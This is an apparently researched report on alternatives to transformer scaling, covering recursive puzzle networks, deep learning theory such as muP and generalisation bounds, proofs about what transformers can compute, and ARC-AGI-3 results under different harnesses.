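### Small recursive networks

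The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) departs furthest from the usual approach of training a large model on a lot of text. It has 27 million parameters and learns to solve puzzles from about 1,000 examples. One of its two small networks takes several steps for each step of the other. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

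The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, uses a single two-layer network, f, for both roles. For a puzzle x, it keeps a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H. It updates the first several times,

z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x)

then updates the second once,

z_H ← f(z_H, z_L)

and repeats the whole cycle. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. That was better than most language models in the comparison, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of the parameters.

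TRM's success also suggests that the two-network hierarchy was not what made HRM work. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after it replaced the hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size and the score fell only slightly. Repeatedly refining an answer seems to have mattered more than the hierarchy.

These models are good evidence that a small network can do a lot by reusing its parameters, but they don't show that a method can replace scale in general. They learn one kind of puzzle at a time and can't hold a conversation or write a program, whereas DeepSeek R1 uses most of its parameters for things other than puzzles. Counting parameters also overstates the saving, because a network that runs many times per puzzle uses far more computation than its size suggests. The best general models have since scored far higher on both benchmarks,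 and nobody has shown how a recursive network of this type would perform with a frontier training budget.

### What a failed trial shows

A failed trial rules out only one version of a method, trained with one recipe at one range of scales. For example, the Performer's results in 2022 suggested that linear attention scaled poorly. Four years later, a model that used a different form of linear attention in three out of four layers beat a well-built transformer at 7 billion parameters. Reusing layers also performed poorly in trials by Narang and colleagues and by Tay and colleagues. Chen and colleagues later used it in their looped models, though growing those models mattered more than looping them.

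*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a general reason to expect false negatives. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better. Researchers may therefore abandon a good idea because it suits neither.

The trials above contain several examples of this. In the tests by Narang and colleagues, product key memory lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.798, a larger improvement than most, but ran at a fourteenth of the transformer's speed because the available software handled it inefficiently. Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless its developers switched off two optimisations in a standard program for running language models. Researchers have also spent years tuning the transformer, and a "shared recipe" is generally one developed for transformers.

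Uneven tuning can also favour the new method. People who propose a method have good reason to tune it carefully and much less reason to tune the baseline, as Wen and colleagues found with AdamW. A win in the inventors' own paper therefore probably overstates how good a rival to the transformer is, though a rival that loses under a transformer's training recipe may be better than that result suggests.

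Hooker's argument also faces a strong economic objection. A company about to spend $100 million on a training run has good reason to look for a more efficient method, and companies do adopt what works. The gated activation functions and simpler normalisation that succeeded in Google's 2021 tests are now standard in models such as Llama and Qwen. Developers have since added mixture-of-experts, recurrent layers and the Muon optimiser.

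All of these fit into existing transformer software. A Gated DeltaNet layer even takes the same kinds of input as the attention layer it replaces. The economic argument is therefore good evidence that no known drop-in replacement is several times better at the scales companies have tried. It is much weaker evidence about a method that would need new chips or several years of tuning to match the transformer, because a company that gave such a method a quick trial would only see it perform worse.

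### Lower costs and better exponents

These methods are appealing partly because they can reduce the memory and time needed to run a model. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a full-attention layer in Olmo 3's configuration stores 512 mebibytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1. In practice, Olmo Hybrid generated between 4% and 81% more tokens per second than Olmo 3, depending on the length of the text. The extra speed helps reasoning models, which write a great deal before they answer, but it doesn't make a model more capable for a given amount of training.

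The training gains are easier to judge beside the roughly 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute budgets:

| Method and source | Gain in training tokens or compute | Time for budgets to grow as much |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid at 7 billion parameters, same loss (Merrill and colleagues) | 1.5-fold | under 4 months |
| Hybrid at 7 billion parameters, same MMLU score (Merrill and colleagues) | 2-fold | 6 months |
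| Muon at 1.2 billion parameters (Wen and colleagues) | 1.1-fold | under 4 weeks |
| MuonH at 1.2 billion parameters (the follow-up paper) | 1.2- to 1.3-fold | 7 to 10 weeks |
| Muon, more optimistic estimate (*Muon*) | 2-fold | 6 months |

Each of these gains is useful, but scaling produces an equal improvement every few months. A single method can stay ahead of scaling for years only if its gain is very large or grows with compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to have done.

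None of the trials here establishes a steeper scaling curve than the transformer's, but they would have missed a modest improvement. When Merrill and colleagues fitted the exponents freely, the exponent for model size was 0.252 for the transformer and 0.226 for the hybrid, and they could not distinguish this gap of more than 10% from noise. If a new method's exponent for compute were 10% better, its gain would grow as c^0.1, where c is its compute. The gain would grow only about 1.26-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, which is easy to overlook in small models, but it would roughly triple between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

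## What the theory of deep learning has explained and contributed

Researchers have to run trials like these because nobody can calculate in advance how well a new design will scale. In that sense theory lags behind practice, and theorists mostly agree. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concedes that engineers train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. It doesn't follow that theory has explained nothing, or that better theory would bring much better models.

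### The guarantee that stopped working

Before deep learning, theory offered a guarantee. A model that does well on its training examples may only have memorised them, and statistical learning theory limits how much worse it can do on new ones. Suppose a learner picks one function from a fixed menu of M functions, using n examples. With 95% probability, every function on the menu has a training error within

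√(ln(40M) / 2n)

of its error on new examples from the same source. For a million functions and 10,000 examples, that is about 3 percentage points. The allowed gap shrinks with more data and grows with the size of the menu, so the formula favours simple models.

A neural network with 1.65 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the bound based on the number of possible settings allows a gap of 1,900 percentage points between training and test error, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 100%.

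Theorists hoped that networks effectively used only a small, simple subset of the functions they could represent. One measure of a class of functions, Rademacher complexity, is how closely its best function can match random labels, on average. If the class can't match random labels but one of its functions matches the true ones, that function has probably captured a real pattern. If the class can match any labels, its complexity is at the maximum and the theory gives no useful guarantee about performance on new data.

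Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran an experiment very close to that definition. They trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1.65 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it got every training image right and 86–89% of new ones. When they replaced the labels with random ones and changed no other setting, the network again got every training image right, but only 9.78% of new ones, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

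Because the architecture, size and training procedure were the same in both cases, any measure of complexity that depends only on those things must give the same value to a network that generalises well and one that doesn't generalise at all. Regularisation couldn't explain the difference either. Switching off explicit regularisation lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on new images by only about three percentage points, and most networks could still fit random labels with some forms of it switched on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks don't have a simple model class even in an "effective" sense, yet they generalise on natural data.

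Theorists responded with bounds that also depend on the trained network, for example on how much its layers can stretch their inputs and how confidently it classifies the training data. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that these bounds can increase with more training data, even though the actual error falls.

They also showed that choosing a different measure would not solve the problem. Nearly all such bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning they hold for every function in a class at once. A forum post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, explains their counterexample. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the signal and D coordinates of random noise, each with variance 1/D, where D is much larger than the number of examples n. One training step gives a linear classifier the right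 weights on the signal, but also adds every training example's noise to the weights. On a new example, the noise contributes only about √(n/D), or 0.03 for a thousand examples and a million coordinates, so the classifier works. On a training example, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and contributes about 1.

Reversing the noise in every training example gives a dataset just as likely as the original, but the noise now contributes −1 each time, and with suitable magnitudes the classifier gets every example wrong. A uniform bound has to cover that dataset too, so it must allow a gap of nearly 100% for a classifier that generalises well. Nagarajan and Kolter got the same result from a real two-layer network. They suspect that training generally produces functions that are simple on a large scale and complicated close to the training points.

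Nobody has yet replaced the old guarantee with one that works for realistic networks. This gap in theory had little visible effect on performance. Image classifiers kept improving through the years when their success contradicted the mathematics.

### Infinitely wide networks

Other researchers gave up on guarantees and tried to describe training itself. A network with thousands of units in each layer is hard to analyse, but the equations often become simpler as the number of units, N, goes to infinity, much as a gas is easier to describe than a hundred colliding molecules. The resulting description depends on how the network's output is scaled.

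Take a network with one hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum over its N units. Theorists first divided that sum by √N. Each parameter then moves by only about 1/√N during training. The N small movements still add up to a normal-sized change in the output, since N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. But with 10,000 units, each parameter moves by about a hundredth, and in the limit the hidden units don't change at all. A straight-line approximation around the starting parameters θ₀ becomes exact:

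f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Training is then linear regression with a fixed set of features. The features affect the result only through the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Theorists can solve this case completely and predict its test error accurately.

The theory leaves out much of what makes deep learning useful. A real image network starts with random filters and learns ones that detect edges or shapes, but in this limit the features stay random. As a result, the theory often predicts that a network needs far more data than it does.

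Mean-field theory divides the sum by N instead of √N. Each parameter must then move by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows to have the same effect on the output (N × 1/N × 1 = 1), so the hidden units change and the network learns features. The theory describes real networks much better but is harder to solve, and for some years it covered only networks with one hidden layer.

### Singular learning theory

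Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, suggests why a neural network's ability to represent a huge range of functions need not stop it from generalizing well. Many different parameter settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more such settings.

A toy case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two parameters, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1, and the correct output is zero. Both parameters must be near zero if the model is ax₁ + bx₂, with two independent inputs, but only one must be if the model is abx. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the settings with a mean squared error below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.0003 in the first model and 0.22 in the second, roughly 700 times as much. A learner that weighs all settings by how well they fit the data will therefore favour solutions surrounded by a larger volume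 of good settings, even if it isn't told to prefer simplicity. The theory replaces the number of parameters with a "learning coefficient", which measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the required accuracy rises.

That describes Bayesian learning, which considers every setting at once, whereas engineers use gradient descent, which follows one path. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of singular learning theory accepts that the theory doesn't explain why gradient descent generalises, but expects the two kinds of learning to be closely related. Another commenter objects that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some functions, but not why those functions are the right ones for real data. Both points seem correct, so the theory appears to explain only how it is possible for very large models to generalise.

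### Why scaling laws hold

A theory that explains scaling exponents would be the most useful for predicting whether a better method could outpace scaling. Simon and colleagues list several candidates, two of which have quite different implications for new methods.

Bahri and colleagues, among others, relate the exponent to the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which examples vary. In simplified form, if D training examples fill a space of d dimensions, the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour shrinks as D^(−1/d). A learner that copies the neighbour's answer has an error proportional to that distance. With d = 10, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. The exponent depends on the method as well as the data. If the true function is smooth, a learner that interpolates linearly between neighbours has an error proportional to the distance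 squared. This doubles the exponent, so halving the error takes only 32 times as much data.

Michaud and colleagues are among those who look for the origin of power laws in the tasks themselves. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, and that the k-th most common is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−1−α). A network that has learned the n most common skills then has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). The exponent comes from the text, so a design that stores each skill in half as many parameters would halve the parameters needed for a given loss at every scale but leave the exponent unchanged. If this were the whole explanation, the search for better exponents would fail, although large constant-factor gains could still exist.

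Theorists can't yet say which explanation of the scaling exponents is right. Simon and colleagues report that no framework reliably predicts the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings, and that the optimizer may also affect them. Liu and Gore offer another explanation, that the softmax fixes part of the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured different exponents for the LSTM and the transformer on identical text, which is evidence that the data alone doesn't determine them.

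### A technique that came from theory

The clearest practical product of this work is maximal update parametrization (µP), which Greg Yang and colleagues used in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) to tune large models with less compute. Engineers must choose settings such as the learning rate before training, and a bad choice can ruin a run. Trying many settings on a very large model takes too much compute, and the best settings for a small model often don't suit a large one.

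The paper's own toy example shows why. Take a network f(x) = VᵀUx, where x is a single number and U and V are lists of n weights. In the standard set-up, the weights in U start with variance 1 and those in V with variance 1/n. One step at a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. Leaving out smaller terms, the output per unit of x changes by

θ·UᵀU + θ·VᵀV ≈ θ(n + 1)

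because UᵀU is a sum of n squares that average 1. A network with 8,192 hidden units therefore changes its output about 32 times as much in one step as a network with 256.

Dividing the learning rate by n corrects the size of the step but makes the two layers contribute unequally. The change becomes about θ + θ/n, and almost all of it comes from updating V. The wider the network, the less its first layer learns, so its features become nearly fixed, as in the neural tangent kernel.

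µP gives each layer its own scaling. It starts V with variance 1/n², multiplies U's learning rate by n and divides V's by n. The change is then

nθ·VᵀV + (θ/n)·UᵀU ≈ θ + θ

Under µP, both layers contribute equally at every width, so a learning rate that works for a narrow network should also work for a wide one. In tests on CIFAR-10 with widths from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold under the standard set-up but stayed stable under µP.

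Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 13 million parameters, used its settings for a 350-million-parameter model the size of BERT-large, and beat the published BERT-large results. The tuning took about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to beat the published results of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. That tuning took 7% of the pretraining compute, whereas trying just two settings on the full model would have taken 200%.

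The method doesn't transfer settings that control regularisation, such as dropout. Evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time comes from experiments with transformers, not from the theory. Simon and colleagues note that even for width, the theory describes the infinite limit and doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well at practical sizes.

The saving from µP is also hard to convert into a compute-equivalent gain, because µP mainly reduces the compute needed for tuning. Wen and colleagues got a speed-up just by correcting AdamW's learning rate, which suggests that the benefit can be large for a team with poor settings. A team that had already found good settings by experiment would gain much less.

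### "Learning mechanics" and its critics

Simon, Kunin and their 12 co-authors believe that results like these are the beginnings of a physics of training, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, infinite limits, simple empirical laws such as scaling laws, theories of training settings such as µP, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems.

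A deep linear network, which has many layers but no nonlinear steps, is one solvable case. It can represent only what a single layer can, but it learns differently, picking up stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones, which may partly explain why they generalise.

The paper's empirical laws include the "edge of stability". Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature s, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. The steps converge only if s is below 2/η, and if s is above 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. When researchers train networks on the full dataset at every step, the curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

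The paper cites image generators as an example of recurring behaviour, since different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Such convergence is encouraging for theorists because one theory might then cover many systems. It is mildly discouraging for anyone hoping that a new architecture will learn something radically better, although two designs can need very different amounts of compute and data to reach the same solution.

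*Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong post, found a stronger case for the existence of some theory of deep learning than for its usefulness. The reviewer thought the field had mostly explained facts already known from experiment. µP was the notable exception, but the reviewer thought engineers could have found its rules by trial or from a toy model, and people the reviewer had talked to said that academic theory of this kind hadn't helped them with language models. In contrast, Simon says in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, that µP was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling. Neither account includes documents from the laboratories, so how much µP has contributed to frontier models remains unclear.

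A commenter on the review took the weak connection between sophisticated theory and frontier models as a sign that theorists should study data instead. That would fit Millidge's view that most recent progress came from data. The reviewer replied that data can't be the whole answer, because a rock doesn't generalise no matter how much data it receives.

A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly retracted the criticism. The reviewer had thought µP was the work of one brilliant individual, but then learned that it grew out of earlier mean-field research, including studies at Google of how signals pass through random networks. So at least one tradition in the field had built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. The reviewer still thought the field was far from an established theory of why networks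 generalise or why particular architectures work.

### Whether missing theory means missing performance

Supporters of theory argue that understanding deep learning would let engineers design networks instead of searching for them. In the Imbue interview, Kunin compares this with bridge-building, where engineers can work out whether a design will stand before they build it. Simon and colleagues also point to steam engines and aeroplanes, which people built before they had the theory and later improved with its help.

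The history of deep learning better supports the view that useful methods come before their explanations. Kaplan and colleagues found their scaling laws by experiment, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the resulting advice with more experiments. Theorists still can't fully explain either result. The Muon optimizer is a mixed case. Simon and colleagues class it as theoretically motivated, but their list of open problems includes why it outperforms simpler methods. In trials by Wen and colleagues, its advantage over a well-tuned AdamW was modest.

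Trial and error can also get close to the best possible design without anyone understanding why it works. Not knowing why transformers work is therefore weak evidence that something much better exists. But nobody can rule it out, because there is no accepted calculation of the least compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A good theory might show that large improvements are possible, or that current methods are already near the limit.

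Simon and colleagues' "discretization hypothesis" leaves both possibilities open. It treats a finite network as an approximation to an ideal infinite one, as a weather model approximates the atmosphere with a grid. On this view, scaling up works because it makes the grid finer. In numerical computing, a better method can also reduce error. Shrinking the step size tenfold reduces the error of the simplest method for solving differential equations about tenfold, but reduces that of a standard fourth-order method about 10,000-fold on smooth problems. No one knows whether deep learning has an equivalent of the fourth-order method. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's technical chief, thinks theory might make training 10% more efficient, or might show that people have been "doing this totally wrong".

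## Proofs about what transformers can and cannot compute

Theorists can't yet predict how well a new design will learn, but they have proved that some designs cannot solve certain problems even with ideal parameters. These proofs are relevant to the existence claim because if no amount of scale lets a transformer do something important, only a different method can do it.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

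Each layer of a transformer processes every position in a text at once, so a longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers. A model with 32 layers does 32 rounds of computation whether the text has ten words or ten thousand. If it has to answer right after reading, it can't do more than those 32 rounds in sequence.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this observation into a theorem about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. Each gate can take any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1). The paper proves that every problem a one-pass transformer can solve is in TC⁰, if the transformer stores its numbers with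 precision proportional to the logarithm of n. This condition is generous, because real models use a fixed number of bits.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual proof, which replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages over many positions, which takes majority gates but only a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers also has a fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

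TC⁰ includes nontrivial problems such as multiplying and dividing long numbers. Most theorists think it excludes checking whether a path connects two points in a network, or whether a set of if-then rules is consistent, but nobody has proved this. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, TC⁰ might even equal P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Both problems would then be in TC⁰, so every claim below that a one-pass transformer cannot solve something depends on a conjecture.

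### Tracking swaps of five objects

Suppose five balls lie in a row in the order ABCDE, and a text lists pairs of positions to swap. The task is to find where ball A ends up after a long list of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives CBADE, and then swapping 3 and 5 gives CBEDA, with A last. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives EBADC, with A in the middle.

Keeping track of a light switch is easier than keeping track of swaps, because only the number of flips matters, and a network can count them all at once. With swaps, the order matters too. A network could apply one swap per layer, but a long list would need more layers than the network has.

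Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain why theorists use this puzzle. It belongs to NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take a limited number of inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. With five or more objects, it is also as hard as any problem in NC¹, because every other problem in the class can be rewritten as a list of swaps. So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the puzzle in one pass for lists of every length. The same structure occurs in stories where people trade coins, in chess games recorded only by each move's starting and finishing squares, and in programs that exchange the values of variables. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses swaps of five variables to test models that predict what a program will do.

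The qualification "lists of every length" matters because a network can process even very long lists in a few steps. Two consecutive swaps amount to one rearrangement, and five objects have only 120 rearrangements. A network can therefore merge all neighbouring pairs at once, then merge the results, halving the list in each round. A thousand swaps take about ten rounds, and a million about twenty.

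Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length n can solve every problem of this type, meaning any that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could solve in one reading. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for inputs of 107 tokens, and that 80 layers, the depth of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, are enough for about 440,000. Each doubling of the length requires four more layers. A deep model may therefore never be given a list of swaps long enough for the 2022 theorem to matter. Under standard conjectures, making the model wider instead would not work, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of n.

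### How written steps change the result

The 2022 theorem does not cover models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token such a model writes becomes part of its input, and it runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. A 32-layer model that writes 5,000 tokens therefore runs 160,000 layers in sequence. To track the swaps, the model can write out the new row after each one, so each step requires only one swap.

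In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing about t tokens. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one square at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token records the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote.

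They also proved a limit in the other direction. A Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Together, the two results show how power grows with the length of the chain:

| Tokens written before answering | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most problems that need an amount of memory proportional to log n |
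| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the swaps, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results depend on four conditions. Precision must grow with the logarithm of n + t. Attention must divide its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignore the rest, whereas real models use the softmax, which gives every position some weight. Each position may attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. Each layer must be able to select part of its input before normalising it, a slight generalisation of the usual design. The upper limits hold without these assumptions about the design. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also imitate any Turing machine if the length of the chain is unlimited.

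The theorems don't show whether such chains are practical. A chain of n³ tokens for a thousand-token input would have a billion tokens. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that long chains are sometimes unavoidable. For example, transformers can solve some problems with about n^1.01 written steps but not with any fixed multiple of n. This result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Earlier theorems implied that n⁹ steps can solve more problems than n steps can. Le and co-authors showed that if n^1.01 steps could do no more than n, then n^1.02 could do no more than n^1.01, and so on up to n⁹, which contradicts the earlier result.

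### Padding, loops and recurrent layers

Writing tokens one after another is slow, so theorists have looked for other ways to add power. One is padding, which adds blank tokens to the input to give the model more positions to compute with. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) reports that enough padding lets a transformer solve everything in TC⁰, but nothing beyond it, since blank tokens add no sequential steps. Looping, which runs the same layers repeatedly, does add steps. With padding and a number of loops that grows as a power of log n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve very quickly in parallel. Theorists believe this class is smaller than P, which would make looping and padding together weaker than a long chain of thought, but they keep most of the computation parallel.

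Another option is to bring back recurrence. State-space models such as Mamba appear to do this, but Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that Mamba and its predecessor S4 are also confined to TC⁰. Mamba's update multiplies each number in its stored state by a separate factor. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so a shallow circuit can combine all the factors at once. For the same reason, the factors can't represent a series of swaps, whose result depends on their order.

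Gated DeltaNet can, in one version. Its update, described earlier, multiplies the stored table by I − 2β·kkᵀ. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β is close to 1, this is approximately

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. Multiplying by this matrix exchanges two entries. The original version of the layer has β in place of 2β, so the closest it comes is [½ ½; ½ ½], which replaces both entries with their average and loses track of which was which. Merrill and colleagues used the swapping version in Olmo Hybrid, but say that Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use the original.

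They also proved that a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can do things that neither kind of layer can do alone. One example is running a program that stores a long list of bits, repeatedly swaps the values of five variables, and then uses one of them to look up a bit. Attention can do the lookup but can't track an unlimited number of swaps. A recurrent layer can track the swaps, but its fixed-size state can't hold an unlimited list. A hybrid can do both, and small hybrids trained on this task stayed accurate as it got longer, while models with only one kind of layer got worse.

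Architectures that can compute more than a transformer are harder to run in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much parallelism is lost by going beyond those limits. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, layers like DeltaNet need circuits about three times as deep as those that suffice for a transformer. Older recurrent networks with nonlinear updates can solve even harder problems, such as finding connections in a graph, but need circuits 16 to 20 times as deep. A modest gain in power therefore seems possible with little loss of parallelism, but a large one would give up much of the parallelism that makes training at scale possible.

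### Representing a solution and learning it

All these theorems concern what a network could compute if somebody chose its parameters perfectly. They don't establish whether training will find those parameters or how much data and compute that would take, though people often treat them as if they did.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal's experiments show the difference. They trained several kinds of network to follow sequences of changes in three systems, each with 60 possible states:

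- the "even" rearrangements of five objects, which are as hard to track as the full swap puzzle
- the even rearrangements of four objects, combined with a dial that has five positions
- a clock with 60 positions

Circuits in TC⁰ can solve the last two. The researchers recorded how many layers each network needed for 90% accuracy. A simple recurrent network learned all three systems with one layer. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. Theory predicts this for the five objects, but it also happened for the four objects and the dial. The experiment doesn't show whether transformers can't represent the fixed-depth solution or can represent it but don't find it in training.

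In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplying numbers with several digits, on logic puzzles and on a problem that requires dynamic programming (building an answer from the answers to smaller problems). They tried prompting the models, training them on questions with answers, and training them to write out their working. GPT-4 did worse when a problem needed a longer chain of dependent steps. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so training is a more likely cause than the TC⁰ limit, at least for that task. Dziri and colleagues also looked at whether the models had learned surface patterns instead of the whole method. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without being able to multiply.

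Their paper also analyses how errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a 100-step calculation comes out right about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, the calculation comes out right 99% of the time. A steep fall in accuracy on longer problems can therefore come from a small error rate, which better training could reduce, rather than from a limit of the architecture. The study's models also predate reasoning models, so its results are better evidence about 2023 systems than about current ones.

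The theorems are even less informative about data and compute. The LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, can track any number of swaps, yet it scaled worse than the transformer on ordinary text in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Greater power in theory therefore doesn't guarantee more efficient learning. Merrill and colleagues nevertheless argue that designers should make an architecture as expressive as they can while keeping it easy to train and run in parallel. They admit it isn't obvious why the ability to track swaps should raise a model's score on MMLU, and offer a theoretical explanation of how it could. Olmo Hybrid's savings in training compute fit their argument, but are far smaller than the proofs about what each architecture can and cannot compute might suggest.

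### What remains out of reach

A model that can write as much as it needs, or use tools, faces no known barrier of this kind. It can follow a million swaps by writing a few lines of code and running them in an ordinary interpreter. Some problems would still take too long to solve, as they would on any computer. The proofs therefore give no reason to think systems built on transformers are close to a ceiling, but they don't show that training will get such systems to use these abilities reliably.

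These proofs suggest where a better architecture could save money. A model that can compute more between tokens may need to write fewer of them. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) presents a proof of this for hybrids that combine attention with DeltaNet. Shorter chains of thought would make reasoning models cheaper to run, and perhaps cheaper to train by reinforcement learning, where generating the chains is part of the cost. Experiments would be needed to measure the saving on real tasks.

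## Predicted limits against the record of current systems

The proofs set no clear ceiling on systems built from transformers, so people who expect these systems to stall have mostly argued from tests that current models fail. If models keep failing one kind of problem as they grow, a method may well be missing. A failure that disappears within two or three releases is much weaker evidence of this, and several of the best-known failures have disappeared that quickly.

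### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to resist memorisation. Each task follows a rule that the solver has to work out on the spot. The first two versions use the coloured-grid puzzles on which small recursive networks did surprisingly well. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

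ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for puzzle-solving skill, and reports that people can solve all of them. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished. With this baseline, ARC Prize can measure how much experience a player needs, as well as whether the player succeeds.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen from below 1% to above 60%, though the first results looked like strong evidence of a missing ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

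ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a second score for Astra, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the program that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company, lets the model save notes but discards its hidden reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and, when the record gets long, summarises older material instead of cutting it off, which OpenAI calls compaction.

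| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than it does without the adapter at maximum effort. In the Standard column, "none" scores twice as high as "low", possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

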